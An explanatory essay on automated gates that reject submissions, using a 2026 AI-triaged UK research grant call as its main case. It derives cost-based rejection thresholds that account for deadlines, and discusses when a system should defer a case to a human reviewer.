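# When automated rejections cannot be undone: weighing errors and deferring to humans in AI gatekeeping

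## What do automated gates decide, and when can a rejection not be undone?

Many organisations let software make the first decision on what people send them. Banks screen payments for signs of fraud, online platforms screen posts, employers screen job applications, and the companies behind chatbots train their models to turn down some requests. An automated gate, or gate for short, is a system that accepts a submission, rejects it or passes it on. Gates sometimes accept what they should reject and reject what they should accept. Someone can usually correct the mistake afterwards, as when a bank releases an honest payment it has held. But sometimes a deadline passes before anyone looks again, and the correction comes too late. The design problem is what a gate should do when it may be wrong and nobody will check in time.

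### The CRANE funding call

CRANE is a network of academics that supports cyber security research in the UK. In the summer of 2026 it invited bids for small project grants. The money came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). AI rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

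CRANE (2026) had given applicants some warning, writing in its call document that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking. In slides for an online talk the same month, CRANE (2026) made any use of AI in evaluation "subject to institutional limitations". Neither text describes the tool, gives a score below which a proposal would fail, or makes clear that software alone could reject an application. CRANE could therefore reject half the applicants before the panel saw their proposals and still comply with the wording of its call, because the panel would make the final ranking of the rest. The call document contains no appeal procedure. It also rules out late applications and changes after submission, so applicants whose proposals the tool rejected could not submit better ones.

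UKRI is stricter about its own competitions. Under its policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, reviewers and panellists may use generative AI only to polish the language of a review, and may not enter any part of the application into it. The policy covers UKRI funding opportunities, but CRANE was distributing money from a grant it already held, under norms it called "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice", so the ban may not have applied to this call. In September 2026 UKRI also announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, without mentioning CRANE. One is an initial triage by UKRI staff. Another is a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made at the time, so no applicant can lose a grant because of it.

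Funders have reason to want gates. *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that applications across 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that people partly blame AI for the volume of applications because it makes them easier to write, but that tighter finances and fewer opportunities have also pushed researchers to compete harder.

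After a backlash from academics, CRANE committed by 5 October to reassessing all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

### Errors, thresholds and deferral

A false rejection occurs when a gate rejects a submission it should have accepted, such as when a spam filter sends a job offer to the junk folder. A false acceptance is the opposite error, such as when the filter lets through a message from a fraudster impersonating a bank. The recipient of an email can usually tell which error has happened. With grants, "should have accepted" generally means that careful experts would have accepted the proposal, but experts disagree.

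An automated gate typically estimates the probability that a submission is bad and rejects it when the estimate exceeds a set value, the rejection threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, it rejects anything that looks more likely bad than good. Raising the threshold to 90 percent limits rejections to submissions it rates as almost certainly bad, but lets more bad ones through. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the next section derives a formula for it. A gate that instead rejects the lower half of a ranking fixes the number of rejections in advance. Whether it rejects a proposal then depends on the other proposals, so in a strong year it rejects good ones.

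A gate can also pass a case to a human reviewer instead of deciding it, which is called deferral or escalation. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona does this for biomedical grants, using three algorithms to pick out proposals with a low chance of selection. In one round the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals, and two human reviewers reinstated 46 of those, more than a third, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a news report. Not all 46 were false rejections in a strict sense. Only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to specialist review won funding, so most of the 46 probably lost in the end, though only after specialists had reviewed them.

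Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six openly available language models score 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils, then compared the results with the original reviewers' and panel members' scores. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best model reached 0.26 against the average reviewer score and 0.17 against the average panel score. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the half that the model scored lowest, with no human check, would discard about three in ten of the proposals in the reviewers' top tenth and nearly four in ten of those in the panel's top tenth, compared with five in ten if half were rejected at random.

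Those models were small and are now dated, and nothing connects them with CRANE's tool, so the figures don't show the limit of what AI can do. Individual reviewers agreed with one another at only 0.24, against 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. Panel members did better, at 0.38. Someone who objects to the CRANE cull only on accuracy would therefore have to object almost as strongly to a cull by a single human reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that such scores are too weak to replace the final panel but might help to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection, which is a much smaller group than the half in the CRANE cull.

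### What makes a rejection irreversible

A rejection is irreversible if its harm remains even when somebody later overturns the decision. Overturning the decision itself is often easy, because someone with the authority can change "rejected" to "accepted" in a database.

A rejection usually can't be undone because a deadline has passed and a corrected application can no longer be considered. Similarly, if a platform removes the announcement of a Saturday demonstration on Friday and restores it on Monday, the post returns too late for anyone to attend. A family whose benefit payment arrives three weeks late, even in full, may already have had an eviction notice. In other cases, the flat or course place the applicant wanted has gone to someone else, and giving it back would mean taking it from a person who did nothing wrong.

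CRANE's rejections can be only partly undone. The network could hold a second review because it had set its own deadline, and that review may yet give a grant to someone the tool wrongly rejected, but it cannot recover the lost time. CRANE had promised results by 11 September and expected projects to start between October and December, so a proposal that depended on hiring a particular researcher in October may have to change. The fund was also limited to about £580,000, enough for eleven grants at the maximum of £50,000, and each reinstated proposal competes for that money with those that passed the first time.

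Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, gives a starker, hypothetical example from employment law. A worker in New Zealand rings a law firm 80 days after losing their job. Under the Employment Relations Act 2000, an employee has 90 days to raise most personal grievances with the employer. The firm's AI intake assistant applies the firm's criteria and classifies the caller as "not a fit", and no lawyer hears of the call. Ten days later the period runs out, and the worker can then proceed only if the employer consents or the Employment Relations Authority gives leave.

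A software vendor claimed that its intake assistant applied a firm's criteria for taking on clients but did not decide whether anyone had a legal case. Strydom, who writes for a consultancy that advises employers on AI governance, replied that these claims contradict each other, because screening out a caller is a decision about the case, made earlier and less openly.

The harm comes from what the caller takes the rejection to mean. The vendor could reply that law firms may turn clients away, and that a refusal leaves the claim as it was, so the worker can call another firm on day 81. That seems right as a point of law, but the caller in the example hangs up believing they have learned something about their case, and may well not call anyone else. A refusal that mentioned the 90-day limit would do far less damage than a bare "not a fit", although the decision would be the same.

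The example also shows that whether a rejection can be undone depends on how much time remains compared with how long a correction takes. Had the worker called on day 5, the same rejection would have left 85 days for somebody to catch it. If the firm reviews its rejected enquiries once a month, a mistake on day 80 will very likely not be corrected before the deadline, even though ten days remain. The Authority may still give leave after day 90, but by then the remedy is slow and uncertain, and it depends on other people.

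### Four combinations

Strydom points out that in the intake example, a lawyer can still turn down an enquiry that the assistant accepts, while a rejected one "reaches no one". At other gates, a rejection can be undone but an acceptance cannot. There are four combinations in all, depending on whether a gate's acceptances and rejections can each be undone.

| | Acceptance can be undone | Acceptance cannot be undone |
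|---|---|---|
| **Rejection can be undone** | An ordinary listing on an online marketplace. The site can restore it tomorrow, or take it down tomorrow. | A bank transfer to a new payee with no due date. The bank can send it tomorrow, but cannot call it back once it has settled. |
| **Rejection cannot be undone** | The caller on day 80. A lawyer can decline after a short conversation, but the claim may lapse if nobody calls back. | A transfer that must arrive today to complete a house purchase, to an account that may belong to a fraudster. |

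With the marketplace listing, both errors are easy to repair, and the gate can reasonably decide alone. With the undated transfer, caution means blocking the payment until someone has looked at it. People who build gates tend to have this case in mind when they treat rejection as the safe choice. On day 80, rejection does the damage, so caution means letting the caller through. The house purchase has no cautious option, since the sale falls through if the gate waits past the end of the day. The only real help is a competent person who can look before then. Sometimes an institution can create a cautious option, for instance by accepting provisionally or by granting a cure period, which is extra time to correct a submission without losing the original filing date.

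The table leaves out the size of the harm. Refusing someone a discount voucher that expires tonight cannot be undone, but hardly anyone would mind. A bank can fully reverse a month-long freeze on the wrong account, but the customer has still had a miserable month. Acceptances that can be undone also take up staff time, such as half an hour for a lawyer or an afternoon for a reviewer, and this adds up at a funder with 57% more applications.

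### A scale of reversibility for AI actions

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting the actions of AI agents into five classes, R0 to R4, by how well someone can undo them. AI agents are programs that use a language model to operate tools such as file systems, databases and email. Waghmare and Sufi start from the premise that permission to use a tool doesn't indicate whether a mistake made with it can be repaired.

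R0 covers actions that only read. R1 covers changes that the agent's side can reverse exactly. This requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent's side can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 covers changes that can be compensated for, leaving a limited and acceptable difference. Destructive operations inside a closed system go into R3 by default. R4 covers disclosure to outsiders, even if someone can delete the stored message later, and any action that the classifier does not recognise. In the standard configuration, the software asks for a person's approval before any action in R2 or above.

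Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Because the reviewer was a co-author relying on AI help, this is weak evidence about accuracy, but it does show how much a class depends on assumptions about who can carry out the repair and who has already seen the change. In one of their database experiments, deleting a newly created table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row that someone else had added in the meantime. Reinstating a rejected applicant in admissions or grants has the same flaw if the place or award has already gone to someone else.

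However, the scale classifies only actions that an agent takes, assuming they succeed as requested, and a gate's rejection can do harm by withholding an action. Suppose the intake assistant records its refusal by changing a field in the firm's database to "declined". The change belongs in R1, among the safest, because the firm can restore the old value and nobody outside has seen the field. If the assistant also emails the caller, the email belongs in R4, but so would an email accepting the caller as a client. The 90-day limit affects neither grade. If the assistant leaves the enquiry unanswered until day 91, there is no action to classify and no request for approval.

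An earlier, more formal scale has the same gap. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four categories: idempotent, such as reading a file; reversible, such as creating a file; compensable, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee; and irreversible, such as settling a financial transaction. It defines an idempotent action as one that leaves the outside world unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Reading an application and then doing nothing would fall into this category, but it may be the worst outcome for the applicant, because the deadline passes whether or not the agent acts.

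Both pairs of definitions are adequate for stopping agents from breaking things, but a gate also needs to record what each person would lose if their submission isn't accepted, and on what date. Waghmare and Sufi already allow an optional field for how long someone has to undo an action. If a gate treated "decline" as an action, that field could hold the time left before the deadline, which would be ten days for the caller on day 80.

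## How should a false rejection be weighed against a false acceptance?

A gate that records what each person would lose, and when, still needs a rule for turning that record into a decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the usual starting point, which is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost. A decision's expected cost is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that error. A gate can therefore be right to choose the decision that is more likely to be wrong. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably honest, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer would.

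### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a submission is bad, R the loss from a false rejection and A the loss from a false acceptance. Each loss measures how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same submission, so a correct decision has zero loss.

If the gate rejects, it makes a mistake only when the submission is good, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of rejecting is therefore (1 − p) × R. If the gate accepts, it makes a mistake only when the submission is bad, so the expected cost is p × A. Rejecting is cheaper when

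p × A > (1 − p) × R

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives p × (R + A) > R, so the gate should reject only when

p > R / (R + A)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for rejection is 0.50. If a false rejection is four times as harmful as a false acceptance, the threshold rises to 0.80. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they regard convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one. The formula assumes that the gate's probabilities are accurate.

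Elkan's card example shows how far the threshold can move. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns it 2%. For a $1,000 payment, A is $1,020 and R is $40, so the bank should refuse it if the chance of fraud is more than about 4%. Operators can apply this reasoning with standard tools such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which can tune a model's threshold to whatever gains and costs the user enters.

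### Adding the deadline

Elkan allows costs to differ from case to case, as they do with the size of a payment, but they can also change with the clock, because a mistake made close to a deadline is less likely to be corrected in time. Let L be the loss if the deadline passes with the rejection still in place, and s the chance that someone finds the error and reverses it before then. The cost of a false rejection is

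R = (1 − s) × L

In an invented case, a false acceptance does 10 units of harm, and a missed deadline does 40 units of harm to a good applicant. A month before the deadline, reviewers catch and reverse 97.5% of false rejections in time, so the expected harm of a false rejection, R, is 0.025 × 40 = 1, and the threshold for rejection is 1/11, or about 0.09. In the last hour, reviewers can't reverse any in time (s = 0), so R is 40 and the threshold is 40/50 = 0.80.

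| Chance of reversal in time (s) | Cost of a false rejection (R) | Rejection threshold | Submission with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 (a month early) | 1 | 0.09 | Reject |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.29 | Reject |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.67 | Accept |
| 0 (the last hour) | 40 | 0.80 | Accept |

The last column follows a submission that is 60% likely to be bad. A month early, rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and accepting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6. In the last hour, the expected loss from accepting is still 6, but the expected loss from rejecting rises to 0.4 × 40 = 16. The gate should therefore accept a submission that it would have rejected a month early, even though the submission is still 60% likely to be bad. Accepting becomes the better choice when the chance of a reversal falls below 62.5%. Even in the last hour, the gate should reject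 a submission that is 90% likely to be bad, because the expected loss is 4 from rejecting it and 9 from accepting it.

The value of s depends as much on whether anyone reviews the rejections as on how much time is left. CRANE had no appeal procedure, so until academics protested, its applicants had little prospect of a reversal, however early the tool rejected them. An operator that never reviews its rejections has an s of zero all month, so in the invented case it should use the threshold of 0.80 from the first day.

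The chance of a reversal, s, also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.09, ten of every eleven borderline rejections are mistakes, and reviewers have to find them. If rejections arrive faster than reviewers can read them, s falls and the threshold should rise.

The formula also treats a reversed rejection as harmless, which favors the operator by understating the harm to applicants. If the delay and worry do an applicant 2 units of harm even when reviewers reverse the rejection, R a month early is nearly 3 and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.23. The threshold for the last hour stays at 0.80.

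### Is irreversibility only a larger cost?

So far, irreversibility has only made R larger. Economists have argued since the 1970s that it also matters because an irreversible choice removes the chance to use information that arrives later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing wild land, and Henry made it separately the same year.

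Suppose a planner can build on a piece of wild land now, or leave it for one period and then decide. Buildings are permanent and yield 5 in each period. The wild land yields 4 in the first period. In the second, it yields 9 if a rare species survives there and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Building now is worth 10. If the planner leaves the land alone but learns nothing before the second period, the best choice then is to build, since 5 beats an average of 4.5. The total is 9, so it is better to build now. But if the planner will know by the second period whether the species has survived, they can keep the land if it is worth 9 and build if it is worth nothing. The second period is then worth 7 on average and the total is 11, so the planner should leave the land alone for now.

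The prospect of learning adds 2 to the value of preserving the land, a gain economists call quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from a related measure in investment theory, the net value of preserving the land when learning is possible, which here is 11 − 10 = 1. The OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It does not require a dislike of risk, since the planner in the example cares only about the average.

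Li (2026) concludes from this work, in *Metis AI*, that "optimization is the wrong paradigm entirely" where the harm from an error is unbounded and irreversible, and that a system that maximises expected value will commit too early. This is a fair criticism of a system that treats each decision as if nothing could be learned afterwards. But the conclusion is too sweeping, because the calculation in favour of leaving the land alone also maximises expected value, over both periods.

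The gate's formula already does this in a crude way, since s is the chance that somebody learns of the mistake and acts in time. Adding a further premium for irreversibility to R would count it twice. But the formula leaves out the chance of learning of a mistake after an acceptance. If the operator can catch half of its false acceptances and revoke them without loss, A falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold in the last hour rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

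The economists' result holds for an all-or-nothing choice, because better information is useful only to someone still free to act on it. But Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the effect can be the opposite for choices of degree.

In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving at an uncertain return. They can't get back what they spend, so the prospect of learning more about the return can be a reason to save more. It can also be a reason to spend more now, because better information makes them better off for any given amount of savings. In Epstein's model, the prospect of learning more leads mildly risk-averse people to save more and strongly risk-averse people to save less.

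Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies using less of a possibly toxic substance now only under conditions they call "quite restrictive but plausible". Responding to this literature, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the irreversibility effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

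This dispute hardly affects a single submission, because accepting or rejecting it is an all-or-nothing choice, but it may matter for budgets. A funder deciding how much money to hold back for successful appeals is in a similar position to Epstein's saver, and can't assume that the prospect of learning more justifies a larger reserve.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Waiting is safe in the land example because the planner can still build later. But suppose a developer will build on the land unless the planner protects it by Friday, and the planner can lift the protection later. Waiting until Monday to learn more about the species would then mean losing the land, so the same argument about learning is a reason to protect it at once.

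A gate facing a deadline is often in this position. If it holds an application at 4pm to gather more evidence, and the call closes at 5pm, it has in effect rejected the application. In the invented case, if nobody is free to review the submission with p = 0.6 in the last hour, holding it has an expected loss of 16, the same as rejecting it, while accepting it has an expected loss of 6. Passing the case to a person helps only if that person decides before the call closes.

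Although "when in doubt, wait" is bad advice for the funder, it is good advice for a gate reviewing a bank transfer with no due date, because the gate can still approve or reject the transfer later.

### The legal parallel: preliminary injunctions

Judges face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party before a trial decides who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote for a US federal appeals court that the judge must "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

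Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, ended its contract with its American distributor, which was holding unsold stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. The distributor sued and asked for an order keeping the contract in force until the trial. Refusing the order might leave the distributor unable to collect damages if it later won, because the manufacturer was close to insolvency, but granting it might help bankrupt the manufacturer before a trial it would have won. The trial judge granted the order, and the appeals court upheld it two to one.

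Posner's formula is to grant an injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order. This is the gate's rule in different letters, with P as the probability that the submission is good. Harm that a payment of damages can repair after the trial does not count, just as the gate's formula ignores a rejection that someone reverses in time. Posner adds any harm to third parties to the side on which it falls.

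Courts can also reduce the harm a wrong decision would cause. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could claim if the order turned out to be wrong. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, notes that a defendant can also post a bond to cover the plaintiff's losses, which may make an injunction unnecessary.

Judge Swygert dissented, objecting that Posner's opinion never gave a number for P, Hp or Hd, that nobody could, and that the formula offered "a seductive but deceptive security". Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, argued that the formula relied on uncertain probabilities, made subjective judgements look objective, and was useless without the numbers. Posner had conceded that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and had offered the formula as a way of showing how they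 fit together. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, finds it helpful for that purpose, but objects that each harm is a range of possible developments, which no single number can represent.

These objections have less force against an automated gate than against a judge. A judge can weigh severe harm against moderate harm without committing to a figure, but software that compares a probability with a threshold already relies on one. A threshold of t implies that a false rejection is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false acceptance, so at 0.9 it is nine times as bad. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 without estimating the harms is still treating the two errors as equally bad.

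Laycock's point about ranges is also a limited objection, because the formula needs only the average loss. A loss equally likely to be 10 or 70 gives the same threshold as a loss certain to be 40.

Disagreement about the average is harder to deal with. Posner thought the shareholders' losses overstated the harm of a bankruptcy, since much of what they lost would pass to creditors. Swygert didn't think a bond could measure the possible destruction of one of only two such manufacturers outside the communist world. A formula can't settle this kind of dispute, but writing one down makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree.

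### Who bears the cost, and who sets the threshold?

Elkan's card example counts the customer's loss only as the $20 that their annoyance costs the bank. Suppose that refusing an honest $1,000 payment also costs the cardholder $2,000, because a booking lapses that night. Including this loss raises R, the cost of a false rejection, from $40 to $2,040. The threshold for refusing a payment then rises from about 4% to 67%, but a bank that counts only its own losses would still use the lower one.

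The most serious practical objection to the rule is that the operator sets the threshold while the applicant bears L. In the invented case, an operator that loses only 1 unit by turning away a good applicant will use the threshold of 0.09 until the deadline. In the last hour it will reject the submission with p = 0.6, which spares the operator an expected loss of 6 units but imposes an expected loss of 16 on the applicant.

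The formula does not limit R to the operator's losses, and Posner counts the harm to both parties and to outsiders. But an operator, unlike a court, may not owe a duty to both sides, so someone else may have to make it count L. For instance, a regulator could set a minimum value for L, or a law could make operators pay for the losses they cause. Some operators could fairly object. A private law firm owes little to a stranger who calls, and may say it has no duty to prevent the caller's loss. The objection is much weaker from a benefits office, which exists to serve the people who apply to it, or from a bank holding a customer's money.

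Even an operator that wants to count the applicant's loss must decide how to measure it. A researcher whom CRANE wrongly rejected lost a chance at a grant, but the money would go to another applicant, so the loss to research is only the difference in quality between the two projects. On that measure L may be small, and a quick, rough cull is easier to defend. Applicants could reply that they spent weeks on their proposals expecting people to assess them, and that a measure of total research quality does not count this. The funder's argument also applies only to competitions. If a late benefit payment leads to a family's eviction, for example, no other claimant receives their home.

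### Harms that resist a price

Some losses have no agreed monetary value. Brooks (2023) quotes an example from 2022, when the US Supreme Court considered whether to suspend a federal workplace rule on Covid-19 vaccination and testing. The states and employers who challenged the rule said it would cost them billions of dollars that they could never recover. The government said it would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court suspended the rule after finding that it exceeded the agency's legal powers.

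An operator rarely needs an exact value for L, the harm from a missed deadline. In the last hour, with A at 10 and p at 0.6, accepting is better whenever L is more than 15, so an operator who can't say whether L is 40 or 400 can still decide to accept. If reasonable people would disagree about whether L is more than 15, the operator has to make a value judgement and should make it openly.

If L is very large, the gate will accept almost anything on the last day. With L at 1,000, for example, the threshold is 0.99. Bray would have courts refuse an injunction to anyone who can't show a serious question on the merits, however great the harm they claim. A gate could similarly cap its threshold at, say, 0.95 and reject anything above that, whatever the value of L. The cap would also limit what applicants could gain by exaggerating their losses.

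### Permanent harm to third parties

A false acceptance can also do permanent harm, often to someone who has never dealt with the gate, such as the target of a threat that a platform leaves online. If A is 400 instead of 10, the threshold in the last hour is 40/440, or 0.09, so the gate should reject the submission with p = 0.6 however late it arrives. The argument for leniency near a deadline therefore applies only where a false acceptance does little harm compared with a missed deadline, or where someone can undo it. It applies to the law firm's caller on day 80.

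Both errors may be permanent and equally bad, as with an urgent transfer to complete a house purchase. If L and A are both 40 and the transfer is 60% likely to be fraudulent, rejecting it has an expected loss of 16 and accepting it has an expected loss of 24. The formula therefore favors rejection, even though there is a 40% chance that this permanently harms a legitimate customer.

Operators can easily overlook third parties, because rejected applicants complain, while the victim of a false acceptance may not know there was a gate. Bray describes a similar bias in the courts, where even the arguments about people outside the case come from the parties. Adding outsiders' losses to A, as Posner's method would require, corrects the calculation, provided the operator remembers to include them. But it does little to answer a victim who objects to having been put at risk for a stranger's benefit,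 and for the gravest harms an operator may prefer a flat prohibition to a threshold. An honest applicant shut out by the prohibition has a similar complaint, however, because they have permanently lost something to make strangers safer.

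## When should the system hand the case to a person?

In the last hour of the invented case, accepting the submission that is 60% likely to be bad has an expected loss of 6, against 16 for rejecting it. A person who reads the submission before the deadline may do better than either automatic choice. But reviewers take time and make mistakes, and sometimes nobody reviews the case before the call closes.

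### Chow's rule

The usual starting point comes from pattern recognition, the study of machines that sort things such as printed characters into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a machine that may abstain should do so when its best decision has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Chow called an abstention a "reject", which is confusing here because a gate that rejects an application has made a decision.

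Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining. The machine should then answer only if the probability that its answer is right exceeds 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the exact probability doesn't matter, since the machine should answer whether it is 88% or 96%.

The same comparison works when one error is worse than the other. In the last hour, a false acceptance carries a loss of 10 and a false rejection a loss of 40. Suppose a reviewer never made mistakes, was always available and added a loss of 0.5 per case. The gate should then defer whenever the expected loss from accepting, p × 10, and the expected loss from rejecting, (1 − p) × 40, are both above 0.5. That covers every submission with p between 5% and almost 99%, so the gate would decide hardly any cases itself.

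*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that operators may struggle to assign a penalty to abstaining. They can instead set a maximum error rate for the automatic decisions and automate as many cases as that allows. But a plain error rate counts a false rejection an hour before the deadline the same as one a month before it, so the operator would have to weight errors by their harm, which brings back the difficulty of setting penalties.

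Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty every time the machine abstains, whatever happens next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that a fixed penalty amounts to assuming that the person who takes over does equally well on every case. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the model also learns where that person tends to go wrong.

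Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. The model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them on. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide those cases even when its confidence is low. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

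*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) simplifies the rule for the case where all errors are equally bad. The system should then defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The paper also gives a way to train a model to follow this rule. The model has one output for each possible answer and one for "defer". Training rewards a high score for the correct answer and, on examples the expert got right, for "defer" as well. The trained system then chooses the output with the highest score. The method needs a record of the expert's past decisions on cases whose right answer is known.

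An operator could instead train the model alone and then compare its confidence with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail, using an example in which the expert perfectly classifies the larger of two groups. A simple model trained alone to fit both groups fits neither, while training that accounts for the expert can fit the model to the smaller group.

At a gate with a deadline, the more accurate option can have the higher expected loss. Suppose a submission arrives in the last hour with p = 0.3, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time on good and bad submissions alike. Accepting is right 70% of the time and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. But accepting has an expected loss of 3, compared with 3.1 for the reviewer's decision, because some of the reviewer's mistakes are false rejections, each with a loss of 40. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows for this because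 the operator can assign any loss to each kind of error and add a further loss for consulting the expert.

### What newer work adds

Many tests of deferral assume a perfect reviewer, but *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, simulated reviewers who make mistakes. Without any review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Adding a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, but adding one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Both runs used a deferral policy set up for a reviewer who never erred. Operators therefore need to measure their reviewers' accuracy, for example by auditing a sample of past decisions.

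Other researchers question whether the person should take over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who learns a patient's history by talking to them, while the model receives only the vital signs. If the doctor decides alone, what the model has learned goes unused, so it may be better to add the history to the model's input. At a gate, the reviewer might phone an applicant, find out why a document is missing and record the answer so that the gate can estimate p again.

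*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the system correct the expert's answer. A forecaster whose temperature predictions are always too high is still useful to anyone who subtracts the error. Correcting the answer of a grant reviewer known to be strict would be harder to defend, because part of the reason for asking a person is to make that person accountable for the decision.

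Training these systems also takes up experts' time. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% as many expert queries. They queried experts only where the answer was likely to change the deferral rule.

### The cost of deferring before a deadline

A gate with a deadline must also allow for the chance that the reviewer is too late. Let q be the chance that a reviewer decides the case in time. The timeout default is what happens to a deferred case if nobody does. The expected cost of deferring is then

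C + q × H + (1 − q) × T

where C is the cost of the review, H is the expected cost of the reviewer's errors and T is the expected cost of the timeout default.

Suppose that reviewing the submission with p = 0.6 in the last hour carries a loss of 0.5, and that the reviewer again errs 10% of the time either way. The submission is good with probability 0.4, and wrongly rejecting it carries a loss of 40, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.6 to H. It is bad with probability 0.6, and wrongly accepting it carries a loss of 10, which adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. H is therefore 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

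Suppose q is 0.6. If the default is rejection, the expected loss from deferring is 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 16, or about 8.2. If the default is acceptance, the last term is 0.4 × 6 and the total is about 4.2. Accepting at once has an expected loss of 6, so deferring is better only when the default is acceptance.

| | Reject now | Accept now | Defer, then reject on timeout | Defer, then accept on timeout |
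|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hour, q = 0.9 | 16 | 6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Last hour, q = 0.6 | 16 | 6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Last hour, q = 0.3 | 16 | 6 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| Last hour, q = 0.1 | 16 | 6 | 15.1 | 6.1 |
| A month early, q = 1 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Deferral beats immediate acceptance only if q is above about 0.76 when the default is rejection, or about 0.13 when the default is acceptance. If the default is the automatic decision with the lower expected loss, an unanswered request wastes only the resources spent on review.

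When a submission arrives a month early, the gate should reject it without asking anyone. Rejecting costs 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a review, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth the money. This assumes that reviewers later catch 97.5% of false rejections. If they catch them by rereading every rejection at 0.5 each, rejecting costs 0.9, still less than the 1.1 for deferring. If nobody rereads rejections, a false rejection costs 40 from the first day. Deferring to a reviewer who is certain to be available then costs 2.7 and is the best of the three options.

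How close the deadline is also affects which cases a person should review. A month before the deadline, with q = 1, the gate should defer submissions with p between about 7% and 21%. In the last hour, with q = 0.6 and the lower-loss default, it should defer those between about 37% and 95%. A gate that always sends reviewers the cases with p nearest 50% would waste their time early in the month on submissions it could reject itself.

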